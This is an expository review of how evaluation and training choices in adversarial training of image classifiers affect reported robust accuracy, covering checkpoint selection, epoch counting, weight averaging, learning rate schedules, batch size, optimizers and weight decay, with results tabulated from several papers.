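A paper that reports training for 200 epochs may have evaluated the last checkpoint, the one that did best on the test images, or the one that did best on a separate validation set. This choice can reverse a comparison between methods. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with SGD and with Muon, a newer optimizer that orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix. At the checkpoints chosen by validation, SGD's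 robust accuracy was 1.95 points higher than Muon's (45.81% to 43.86%). At the last checkpoints, Muon's was higher by the same margin (43.68% to 41.73%).

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), BETA-AT performs about as well as its competitors when every method is evaluated at its best validation checkpoint, and much better when every method is evaluated at its last. Both comparisons are fair, but the second mainly favors methods that resist robust overfitting, which early stopping can also prevent without extra training.

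Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images makes the reported accuracy too high on average. Each checkpoint's test score differs from its true accuracy by chance, depending on which images are in the test set, and picking the highest score favours checkpoints whose scores overstate their true accuracy.

To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint. The chosen model had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. (Both errors are higher than 43.2% because this experiment used a smaller ResNet-18.) Choosing the checkpoint on the test set therefore lowered the error by about 0.2 points, much less than keeping the last checkpoint raises it. But 0.2 points is still more than half of the 0.34 points that separate TRADES models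 at 0.031 and 8/255, a difference large enough to change a method's rank in 2020. The estimate also comes from one run, and a team that also uses the test images to choose the learning rate and the loss weight has many more chances to pick a lucky result.

It may seem surprising that 1,000 images are enough. With n validation images and a robust accuracy p of about 53%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

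$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{1000}} \approx 1.6\ \text{points},$$

compared with 0.5 points for the full test set of 10,000. However, every checkpoint faces the same 1,000 images, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. Only the images on which two checkpoints disagree affect their ranking. If they disagree on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 8 points but not to rank two checkpoints half a point apart. Near the peak this hardly matters, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal checkpoints costs little.

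A validation set this small is less suited to choosing between models that perform almost equally well. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 validation images to pick the checkpoint within each run and the better of two runs. Their baseline runs had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, so the choice between runs must have been close to random.

### The attack used to choose

Evaluating every epoch with AutoAttack would take too long, so researchers usually use a faster attack to choose the checkpoint. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), for example, runs PGD on the validation set after each epoch to decide when to stop training, and uses AutoAttack only to test the finished models. Researchers who do this assume that the same checkpoint would perform best against both attacks.

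The best checkpoint under one attack may not be the best under another. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) trained a ResNet-18 against ℓ2 PGD and tracked its validation accuracy under PGD and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximizes a different loss. Accuracy could improve against one attack while declining against the other, even though both used the ℓ2 norm. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) defines its "best" checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy and warns that the last checkpoint may do better under other attacks.

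The checkpoint selected as "best" can score more than a point lower under AutoAttack than the last checkpoint. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) introduces a method that recombines earlier weight updates to avoid robust overfitting. With one version of it on WRN-34-10, the "best" checkpoint, chosen by PGD-10 on validation images, scored 52.23% under AutoAttack, and the last checkpoint scored 53.89%. The gap may be due to the weaker attack used for selection or to the small validation set. The method is also tuned on 1,000 held-out images, and if the same images were used to choose the checkpoint, they were no longer an independent test.

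Ordinary training has a similar problem. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares loss-based validation criteria with accuracy and other target metrics, because the criterion a team uses effectively determines which model it selects. In adversarial training, the criterion includes an attack with its own epsilon, step count and number of restarts, so "early stopping on a validation set" is an incomplete description.

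### TRADES at 76 and 100 epochs

Zhang and colleagues describe training TRADES for 100 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. Their released code follows the same schedule but stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut. Rice and colleagues point out this difference in a footnote. When they ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first cut performed best on the test images, so robust overfitting begins almost exactly where the released code stops.

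Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for their Wide ResNet. Rice and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the released TRADES code, using the 200-epoch schedule from their own experiments. Under their own attack, robust error rose 5.6 points, from 45.0% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training. Their main text gives 44.1% for the best checkpoint, measured with the TRADES team's slightly weaker attack.

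Someone who followed the paper's description and kept the model from epoch 100 would probably lose less than that, because the shorter schedule ends before overfitting has fully developed, as Rice and colleagues observe. They also tried both schedules on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. Of the four combinations of schedule and network, only the short schedule on the ResNet-18 showed no visible decline. A team that checked the stopping point on a small model to save time could wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

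According to Rice and colleagues, the TRADES result depends on choosing an early checkpoint by its test performance. The code fixes the stopping epoch at 76, but a reader can't tell from that number whether test images were used to choose it.

With the right number of epochs, a run may not need checkpoint selection. In single-step training with a learning rate that rises and then falls to zero, Rice and colleagues ended a 50-epoch run at 53.22% robust error, slightly lower than the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with stepwise cuts (53.7%). Too few epochs gave a weaker model, and too many brought robust overfitting back. But finding the right number takes a search, and searching on the test images would leak information, just as choosing a checkpoint on them does.

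### What an epoch counts

The meaning of "epoch" becomes ambiguous when a team adds images from outside the original training set. In one experiment, Rice and colleagues used batches that were half CIFAR-10 and half extra images. They counted one pass over CIFAR-10 as an epoch, so each epoch took twice the usual computation.

Gowal and colleagues used the same half-and-half mix but counted epochs differently. They trained for 19,500 steps on batches of 1,024 images, about 20 million images, and divided by the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 to get 400 "CIFAR-10-equivalent epochs". Only 512 images in each batch came from CIFAR-10, so the run passed over that dataset about 200 times, which would count as 200 epochs under the convention of Rice and colleagues.

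The difference grows with the amount of added data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added up to 50 million CIFAR-10-like images made by a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They count every 50,000 training images as an epoch, whatever the mix of original and generated images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used up to 100 million generated images in the runs they used to predict how robustness grows with scale. They trained on each image about once and counted 100 million images as 2,000 traditional epochs. Their most robust model was trained on 500 million samples, or 10,000 traditional epochs. In an appendix, they also use "epoch" for a pass through a whole set of 100 million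 images, so 1.5 of these epochs equal 3,000 traditional ones.

The numbers of passes below follow from the stated batch sizes and mixes, as do the approximate numbers of weight updates.

| Run | Stated epochs | Images drawn | Passes over CIFAR-10 | Passes over added images | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 only | 200 | 10 million | 200 | None added | 78,000 |
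| Gowal and colleagues, 500,000 added | 400 | 20 million | 200 | 20 | 19,500 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1 million added | 400 | 20 million | 120 | 14 | About 39,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 million added | 2,400 | 120 million | 480 | 4.8 | About 60,000 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 100 million generated | 2,000 | 100 million | 0 | 1 | About 50,000 |

In the first two rows, the run with twice as many epochs made a quarter as many weight updates, because its batches were eight times larger. Someone who copied "400 epochs" into a program that defines an epoch as a pass over CIFAR-10 would train for twice as long as Gowal and colleagues did.

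### Weight averaging

Weight averaging makes the result depend less on the exact stopping point. Gowal and colleagues keep a second copy of the weights, θ′, and move it slightly toward the current weights θ after every update:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Weight averaging leaves training unchanged, and the averaged copy of the weights is tested. Weights from k updates ago count in proportion to τᵏ, so with a decay rate of τ = 0.995 the average mostly covers the last few hundred updates.

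When training used only CIFAR-10, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, more than the 1.11 points gained by switching from the standard loss to TRADES. With 500,000 extra images, averaging added 0.73 points. The averaged model also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so a stopping rule that was a few epochs off would lose little. Without averaging, the peak was brief and came shortly after the second cut in the learning rate, whereas Rice and colleagues found theirs after the first.

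The 2023 study of reweighted updates also tested stochastic weight averaging, which averages checkpoints collected after the first learning-rate cut. Without averaging, a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.02% at its best checkpoint to 42.48% at its last. With averaging, it fell from 48.93% to 48.61%. On WRN-34-10, averaging reduced the drop from 4.99 points to 1.13.

SVHN was an exception, with the averaged model scoring 40.24% under AutoAttack, well below the 45.72% of an ordinary model stopped early. This is possibly because robust overfitting on SVHN can begin before the first learning-rate cut, in which case averaging starts too late and combines weights that have already deteriorated.

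Wang and colleagues list weight averaging with τ = 0.995 among their standard settings, yet their model trained on CIFAR-10 alone still lost 9 points between its best and last checkpoints. Averaging over a few hundred updates can smooth out short-term changes, but the averaged model still gets worse along with the current weights when the decline lasts 300 epochs.

### Training with large synthetic datasets

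Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting, but a common view is that 50,000 images are too few to learn robustness from. If so, more images should help. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images in 2020, robust error no longer rose steadily. But it still varied by almost 10 points across checkpoints, so they had to choose the checkpoint carefully.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea more systematically by changing only the number of generated images. They trained each WRN-28-10 in the table for 400 epochs of 50,000 images. In the runs that used generated images, these made up 70% of each epoch. The best epoch is the one with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on a validation set.

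| Generated images | Average uses of each | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |

As the number of images grows, the best epoch moves toward the end of the run, until the last checkpoint performs as well as the best one. In every run with generated data, the network still saw each original CIFAR-10 image about 120 times, so repeating some images does no obvious harm if most of the data is new.

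Whether longer training helps also depends on the amount of data. With 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the last checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, increasing it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13% and left the last checkpoint's accuracy below 45%.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still describe robust overfitting as a known problem of adversarial training and call the recipe of Wang and colleagues arguably the most effective remedy so far. They use it with 1, 20 and 50 million generated images. Robust overfitting persists without extra data. For example, in the 2026 experiments of Yan and colleagues, the SGD model lost 4.08 points between its best and last checkpoints.

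The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks overfit sooner on lower-quality images, and they had to add a term for this to their formula for predicting a model's loss. The networks in these experiments saw almost every image only once, so memorizing repeated images can't be the main explanation. More likely, the networks learned features of the generated images that real photographs don't have.

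## Learning rate schedules and batch size

Robust overfitting often begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate, so the schedule affects both how robust the best checkpoint is and when it occurs. Published schedules vary widely. In the 21 sets of CIFAR-10 settings that Pang and colleagues tabulated in 2020, the initial rate ranges from 0.01 to 0.3, apart from one method that starts at zero and rises to 0.2. The first cut comes between epochs 38 and 150. Only five methods use the most common timing, a 200-epoch run with cuts at epochs 100 and 150.

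### Common schedules

A piecewise schedule holds the learning rate constant and cuts it sharply at chosen epochs. A multiple-step schedule makes many small cuts, and a linear schedule replaces a cut with a straight decline. A cyclic schedule rises from zero to a peak and returns to zero. A cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave from its starting value down to zero. For a run of T epochs, the cosine and cyclic schedules that Rice and colleagues tested have these rates at epoch t:

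$$\eta_{\text{cosine}}(t) = \frac{0.1}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big), \qquad \eta_{\text{cyclic}}(t) = \begin{cases} 0.2\cdot\dfrac{t}{0.4\,T} & t \le 0.4\,T\\[6pt] 0.2\cdot\dfrac{T-t}{0.6\,T} & t > 0.4\,T\end{cases}$$

The table gives the learning rate at five points in a run. The first five schedules come from Rice and colleagues and the exponential one from Gowal and colleagues.

| Schedule | Rule | 20% of run | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
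|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Multiple-step | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs of 500 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Linear | 0.1 until epoch 100, falling to 0.01 at epoch 150, then constant until 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cyclic | 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, back to 0 at epoch 200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.017 |
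| Cosine | 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0006 |
| Exponential | 0.1 to 0.001 over 200 epochs, falling about 11% every 5 epochs | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Schedule names are not standard. Gowal and colleagues use "multistep" for a schedule with two tenfold cuts in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues call this "piecewise decay" and use "multiple decay" for a schedule with nine small cuts.

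### Sudden cuts and smooth declines

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the first five schedules. Robust overfitting appeared under all of them, and piecewise decay gave the best checkpoint. Under piecewise decay, robust error drops suddenly after the first learning rate cut. The smoother schedules dampen this drop, and overfitting raises the error again before it gets as low. Most of them reached their best checkpoint well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule reached its best near the end, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best checkpoint and the final model worse.

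From this, Rice and colleagues conclude that a single sudden jump produces the peak performance. Their experiment supports the ranking of the schedules better than it supports this explanation, because the schedules differ in more than smoothness. For example, the cyclic schedule peaks at twice the usual rate, and the multiple-step schedule runs for 500 epochs. Rice and colleagues also report no repeat runs with other seeds.

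Their other runs suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate falls below some level, which varies with the dataset. That would explain why overfitting started early on SVHN, where the initial rate was only 0.01. On ImageNet, a released ℓ2 model had trained for 100 epochs at 0.1 and at least ten at 0.01. It changed little with further training at 0.01 and deteriorated only once the rate dropped to 0.001.

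High learning rates seem to limit overfitting. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) measured how far, on average, an image has to move for a network's prediction to shift from one class to another. In adversarial training, a large initial rate increased this distance and narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. In ordinary training, the distance shrank after each cut in the rate. However, a narrow gap doesn't guarantee a robust model, since a network that learns little from its training images also has one.

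Gowal and colleagues compared three schedules on WRN-28-10, with and without 500,000 extra images, and measured robust accuracy with their strong combination of attacks.

| Schedule | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Cosine | 47.49% | 57.87% |
| Exponential | 47.73% | 56.56% |

The piecewise figures are means of ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.25 points. Piecewise decay beats cosine by 3.31 points without extra images, far more than chance would explain, and by 0.54 points with them.

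On the much larger WRN-70-16, with extra images and weight averaging, the cosine schedule was 0.24 points ahead. Gowal and colleagues therefore used cosine for their final models trained with extra data, but kept piecewise decay for those trained without it, including a WRN-70-16.

The best schedule probably depends on the amount of data. When extra images reduce overfitting, a network can benefit from the low rates at the end of a cosine run instead of getting worse. The evidence that the best schedule depends on model size is much weaker. A lead of 0.24 points is about one standard deviation of the repeated runs on the smaller network, and the comparison on the larger network also included weight averaging. Averaging and a falling learning rate both reduce the noise from large updates, so averaging could make the schedule matter less at any model size. Separating these effects would require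 training small and large networks under both schedules, with and without extra data and averaging, using several seeds.

Gowal and colleagues also caution that better schedules than the ones they ranked may exist, and that the best one may depend on the architecture and the training method. They point out that smooth schedules have the advantage of making the result less dependent on exactly when training stops.

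### Tuning the piecewise schedule

Rice and colleagues found piecewise decay the most effective schedule, then varied its parts one at a time on a ResNet-18. They left out the second cut in the learning rate because most of the overfitting happens soon after the first.

| Change from the baseline | Values tried | Best robust error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Start at 0.1, cut to 0.01 at epoch 100 | 46.7% |
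| Epoch of the cut | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 47.4%, 47.3%, 46.9%, 47.3% |
| Starting rate | 0.06, 0.08, 0.3, 0.5 | 47.4%, 46.7%, 48.7%, 51.0% |
| Rate after the cut | 0.006, 0.008, 0.03, 0.05 | 46.0%, 46.1%, 47.8%, 49.3% |

They don't report how much these errors vary between seeds. Gowal and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points, which is a rough guide, although it comes from a different network and attack. If it applies here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so differences below about 0.65 points could easily be due to chance.

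By that measure, a starting learning rate that is too high clearly does harm. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 2.0 points of error, and raising it to 0.5 adds 4.3. Cutting the rate too little also does harm. Cutting it only to 0.05 adds 2.6 points, and cutting it only to 0.03 adds 1.1.

The epoch at which the learning rate is cut matters much less. Moving the cut anywhere from epoch 60 to 100 changes the error by at most 0.7 points, with no steady trend, since epoch 80 does better than both 70 and 90. Much earlier cuts probably reduce accuracy more. Gowal and colleagues shortened their whole piecewise schedule, which makes its first cut halfway through the run. Robust accuracy fell from 50.80% with 200 epochs to 49.89% with 100 (first cut at epoch 50) and 47.25% with 50 (first cut at epoch 25). The shorter runs also had fewer epochs after the cut, so the earlier cut may not explain the whole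 drop.

The only apparent improvement came from using a lower learning rate after the cut. Rice and colleagues put the gain at 0.5 points in their text, but their table shows a gain of 0.7, with error falling from 46.7% to 46.0%. This is barely distinguishable from chance, and they used the test images to choose the best checkpoint of every run. Still, error rises steadily across all five rates from 0.006 to 0.05, which suggests a real trend. Since 0.006 was the lowest rate they tried, the best value could be lower.

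### Batch size and the linear scaling rule

A learning rate is hard to interpret without the batch size, because the batch size determines how many updates the network makes in each epoch. On CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cuts the updates per epoch from 391 to 98. If the learning rate stays the same, the weights move about a quarter as far in total.

The linear scaling rule, which comes from large-batch training on ImageNet, compensates by multiplying the rate by the same factor as the batch size. To see why, compare k updates on small batches with one update on all of those images together. If g_j is the average gradient on small batch j, the two procedures give

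$$\theta_{t+k} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(\theta_{t+j}), \qquad \theta' = \theta_t - \eta'\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(\theta_t)$$

If the gradients change little over the k updates, the results match when η′ = kη. In adversarial training, this also requires the attacked images to stay roughly the same, since the attack depends on the current weights.

Pang and colleagues tested the rule on two networks, with a base learning rate of 0.1 at batch size 128. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10.

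| Batch size | Scaled rate | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.05 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 0.1 | 53.58% | Same | 56.60% | Same |
| 256 | 0.2 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 0.4 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

Scaling the learning rate helped in all six comparisons, and most on the Wide ResNet at batch size 512, where it recovered 5.32 of the 6.43 points lost. This loss was not visible in clean accuracy, which was 86.29% with the unscaled rate and 86.47% with the scaled one.

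Rice and colleagues found that a starting learning rate of 0.3 was harmful when training a ResNet-18 with batches of 128. Pang and colleagues used batches of 512, and a rate of 0.4 gave them nearly the same robust accuracy as their default. A learning rate of 0.4 reported without the batch size could therefore be a good setting or a bad one.

Weight decay may explain part of the accuracy lost when the learning rate is not scaled with batch size. Each update shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, so a run with a quarter of the updates applies about a quarter of the total shrinkage unless the rate is raised fourfold.

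Gowal and colleagues also scaled the learning rate, but with a different base. They multiplied 0.1 by the batch size divided by 256, with a minimum of 0.1. At batch size 512, this gives 0.2, half the rate that Pang and colleagues used. Readers therefore cannot determine the rate from a paper that mentions "linear scaling" without giving the base.

The two teams found different effects of batch size. With a learning rate of 0.1, Gowal and colleagues got nearly the same robust accuracy with batches of 128 (50.80%) and 256 (50.74%). For Pang and colleagues, the same increase in batch size lowered robust accuracy by 1.38 points on ResNet-18 and 3.70 on WRN-34-10. The training schedules may explain the difference. Both teams first cut the rate at epoch 100, but Pang and colleagues trained for only five epochs at 0.01 before cutting it again, while Gowal and colleagues trained for 50. Doubling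 the batch size halves the number of updates in that phase, which may leave too few when it lasts only five epochs. This explanation is tentative because the teams also used different networks and evaluation attacks.

They also found different best batch sizes. Pang and colleagues got their highest scores at 128, the size for which earlier work had developed their default settings. When Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, they gained 0.88 points by moving from 128 to 512, but 256 and 1,024 brought no gain. When they added extra images, robust accuracy rose steadily from 56.71% at batch size 128 to 58.41% at 1,024.

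Weight averaging needs a similar adjustment, because its decay rate τ applies once per update. Gowal and colleagues define τ = 0.995 for every 1,024 images and use its square root, about 0.9975, with batches of 512. Without that change, the average would cover half as many images.

### Warm-up

Learning rate warm-up raises the rate gradually from zero at the start of training. Pang and colleagues tried linear warm-ups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs before their usual piecewise schedule. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.14 to 0.39 points on ResNet-18 and by 0.06 to 0.44 points on WRN-34-10.

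All six results are slightly below the baseline, as were the six for epsilon warm-up. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the twelve runs share only two baseline runs, one for each network, and a slightly lucky baseline would make every run compared with it look worse. The safest conclusion is that warm-up makes little difference at a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 128. It could still help with higher rates or larger batches, where early updates are more likely to make training unstable.

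### Optimizers

Pang and colleagues also compared six optimizers. Besides SGD with momentum, they tried Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, and two versions of gradient centralization, which subtracts the mean from each gradient. They also tried Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, and AdamW, which does the same but applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

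| Optimizer | Initial rate | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.1 | 82.52% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 0.1 | 82.83% | 48.22% | 86.80% | 51.93% |
| SGD-GC (centralization) | 0.1 | 82.77% | 48.33% | 86.70% | 51.75% |
| SGD-GCC (centralization) | 0.1 | 82.93% | 48.51% | 86.67% | 51.65% |
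| Adam | 0.0001 | 83.20% | 44.04% | 81.00% | 46.52% |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 81.68% | 42.39% | 80.72% | 45.79% |

The four versions of SGD are within 0.54 points of one another under AutoAttack on each network. Adam and AdamW score 4.5 to 6.4 points lower than SGD with momentum, but Pang and colleagues tried only one learning rate for them. A badly chosen rate hurts SGD substantially, so we can't conclude from this comparison that Adam is worse when properly tuned. On WRN-34-10, both Adam and AdamW also lose more than 5 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that the rate may have suited that network poorly.

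Pang and colleagues' description suggests that they kept their default weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for AdamW. If so, AdamW had a further disadvantage, because it trained with almost no weight decay. At each update, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, which here is 5 × 10⁻⁸. For SGD the same product is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times larger, and momentum increases the shrinkage further.

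Even a well-tuned comparison depends on which checkpoint each optimizer keeps, as the 2026 experiments of Yan and colleagues with SGD and Muon showed.

### Two schedules in one paper

Researchers have not settled on one schedule since 2020, and a single paper may use more than one. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes RPAT, which adds a loss term that encourages a network's outputs to change smoothly between a clean image and its attacked version. To save time when adding RPAT to four established methods, Wang and Liu follow Pang and colleagues in training for 110 epochs and cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. They train for 200 epochs, with cuts at epochs 100 and 150, when they compare a stronger version of RPAT with twelve recent methods, because those methods usually use that schedule.

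Wang and Liu state both schedules and their reasons for them, but the 110-epoch schedule affects one of their arguments. With it, the last RPAT checkpoint is nearly as robust as the best one (47.60% against 48.00% under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training with RPAT on CIFAR-10). They take such small differences as evidence that RPAT avoids serious robust overfitting. However, the schedule leaves only ten epochs after the first learning rate cut, so overfitting has little time to develop with any method. The same table gives no last-checkpoint scores for the four methods without RPAT, which would have shown how much of the stability comes from the schedule.

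The 200-epoch experiments don't settle the question either, because there Wang and Liu combine RPAT with ReBAT, a 2023 method that uses weight averaging and a different learning rate schedule. ReBAT halves the learning rate at each cut instead of dividing it by ten, so the rate ends at 0.025 instead of 0.001. ReBAT alone loses almost nothing between its best and last checkpoints (50.72% and 50.70%), so RPAT has little overfitting to prevent.

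ReBAT's success also limits how far the tuning results of Rice and colleagues apply. In their experiments, halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 instead of cutting it tenfold raised the best robust error by 2.6 points. ReBAT makes the same small cut and still outperforms ordinary training with weight averaging, by 50.72% to 49.89%. Averaging probably offsets the noise from the higher rate, but ReBAT also changes the loss, so the schedule's own contribution is unclear.

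Wang and Liu took the best available scores for the twelve competing methods from the original papers, two later papers and their own reproductions. For one of these methods, MMA, Pang and colleagues list an original schedule of 128 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.3 and cuts at epochs 51, 77 and 102. The results table doesn't identify the source of each score, so it is unclear whether MMA's came from that schedule or the 200-epoch one.

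## Weight decay and other settings outside the schedule

The learning rate also controls how strongly weight decay acts. Without momentum, one update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g + d\,\theta) = (1-\eta d)\,\theta - \eta\, g$$

With learning rate η and weight decay d, every update shrinks each weight by the fraction ηd and then takes a gradient step on the loss. Under SGD, adding a penalty of (d/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ to the training loss has the same effect. Suppose the weight decay is 5 × 10⁻⁴, the learning rate is 0.1 and the momentum coefficient is 0.9. The weights would then shrink by about 18% over a CIFAR-10 epoch if the loss gradient did not offset the decay. With a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, they would shrink by about 4%.

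### Three common values

Pang and colleagues tabulated 21 sets of CIFAR-10 settings, of which nine use a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight use 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four use 1 × 10⁻⁴. They think 2 × 10⁻⁴ became common because Mądry and colleagues used it, while 5 × 10⁻⁴ is a usual choice in deep learning generally. Pang and colleagues trained two Wide ResNets at each value and left the other settings at their defaults.

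| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

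According to the abstract, a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. This figure comes from WRN-34-10, whose PGD-10 accuracy falls by 7.15 points when weight decay is reduced from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. Its AutoAttack accuracy falls by 5.76 points. "Slightly different" understates a fivefold change, but even a reduction to 2 × 10⁻⁴ lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 3.47 points, far more than the variation between seeds.

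WRN-34-20 has about four times as many weights as WRN-34-10, but when trained with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, it scores 3.16 points lower under AutoAttack than WRN-34-10 trained with 5 × 10⁻⁴.

This barely shows in clean accuracy, which varies by less than 0.3 points on WRN-34-10. Pang and colleagues also found similar clean accuracy at all three weight decay values when they trained that network on unaltered images. Someone who chose the weight decay in ordinary training, or by clean accuracy alone, would have no reason to prefer 5 × 10⁻⁴.

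The effect extends to other training methods, including TRADES, but its size varies. Raising the weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ added 1.07 points under AutoAttack in a 15-epoch run with a single-step attack. The same change added 1.42 points in "free" adversarial training, which saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the weights and the attack.

### Why more weight decay helps

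The learning curves of Pang and colleagues suggest one reason. With a small weight decay, the network learns faster at first, but robust overfitting also starts earlier. Overfitting starts well before the learning rate cut at epoch 100 when weight decay is 1 × 10⁻⁴ or 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the network has already deteriorated by then. This would also explain the smaller gains in short runs, which leave less time for overfitting.

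Pang and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 in the runs with low weight decay, just before overfitting began. These runs reached the same clean accuracy as the run at 5 × 10⁻⁴ but were still less robust, so early overfitting doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The control is imperfect because cutting the learning rate so early may itself reduce robustness to some extent, and it further lowers the total shrinkage of the weights. Cutting the rate at epoch 40 in the 5 × 10⁻⁴ run as well would have made the comparison fairer.

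Their other explanation is that weight decay widens the margins, the distances from images to the decision boundary. They plotted slices of the space around individual images, with one axis in the direction of a PGD-10 attack and the other in a random direction. The region of correct predictions was larger with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ than with 1 × 10⁻⁴. But a wider margin is more a description of robustness than a cause of it, since a network resists every allowed attack on an image exactly when the nearest wrong prediction is more than epsilon away.

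Weight decay may also act through batch normalization. If a normalization layer follows a layer of weights, multiplying those weights by a constant leaves the network's output unchanged, so their size alone can't make the network more or less robust. Their size does affect how fast their direction changes during training. The gradient grows as the weights shrink, so the relative size of each update is proportional to η/‖θ‖², where η is the learning rate. Halving the weights therefore has the same effect on that layer as quadrupling the learning rate. More weight decay may help partly by keeping updates large, which would fit the evidence that high learning rates limit robust overfitting. To separate this from the other explanations, one could change the weight decay while adjusting the learning rate to keep η/‖θ‖² the same.

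### Finer sweeps

Pang and colleagues point out that Rice and colleagues had already varied weight decay, but only in tenfold steps from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5. That range starts at the best of the three common values, so it could not show how much worse the lower ones are.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a much narrower range on DS-Net, a network that combines four kinds of building block and learns how much weight to give each. They trained on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at an epsilon of 0.031.

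| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.50% | 48.28% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.00% | 49.69% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.39% | 54.14% |
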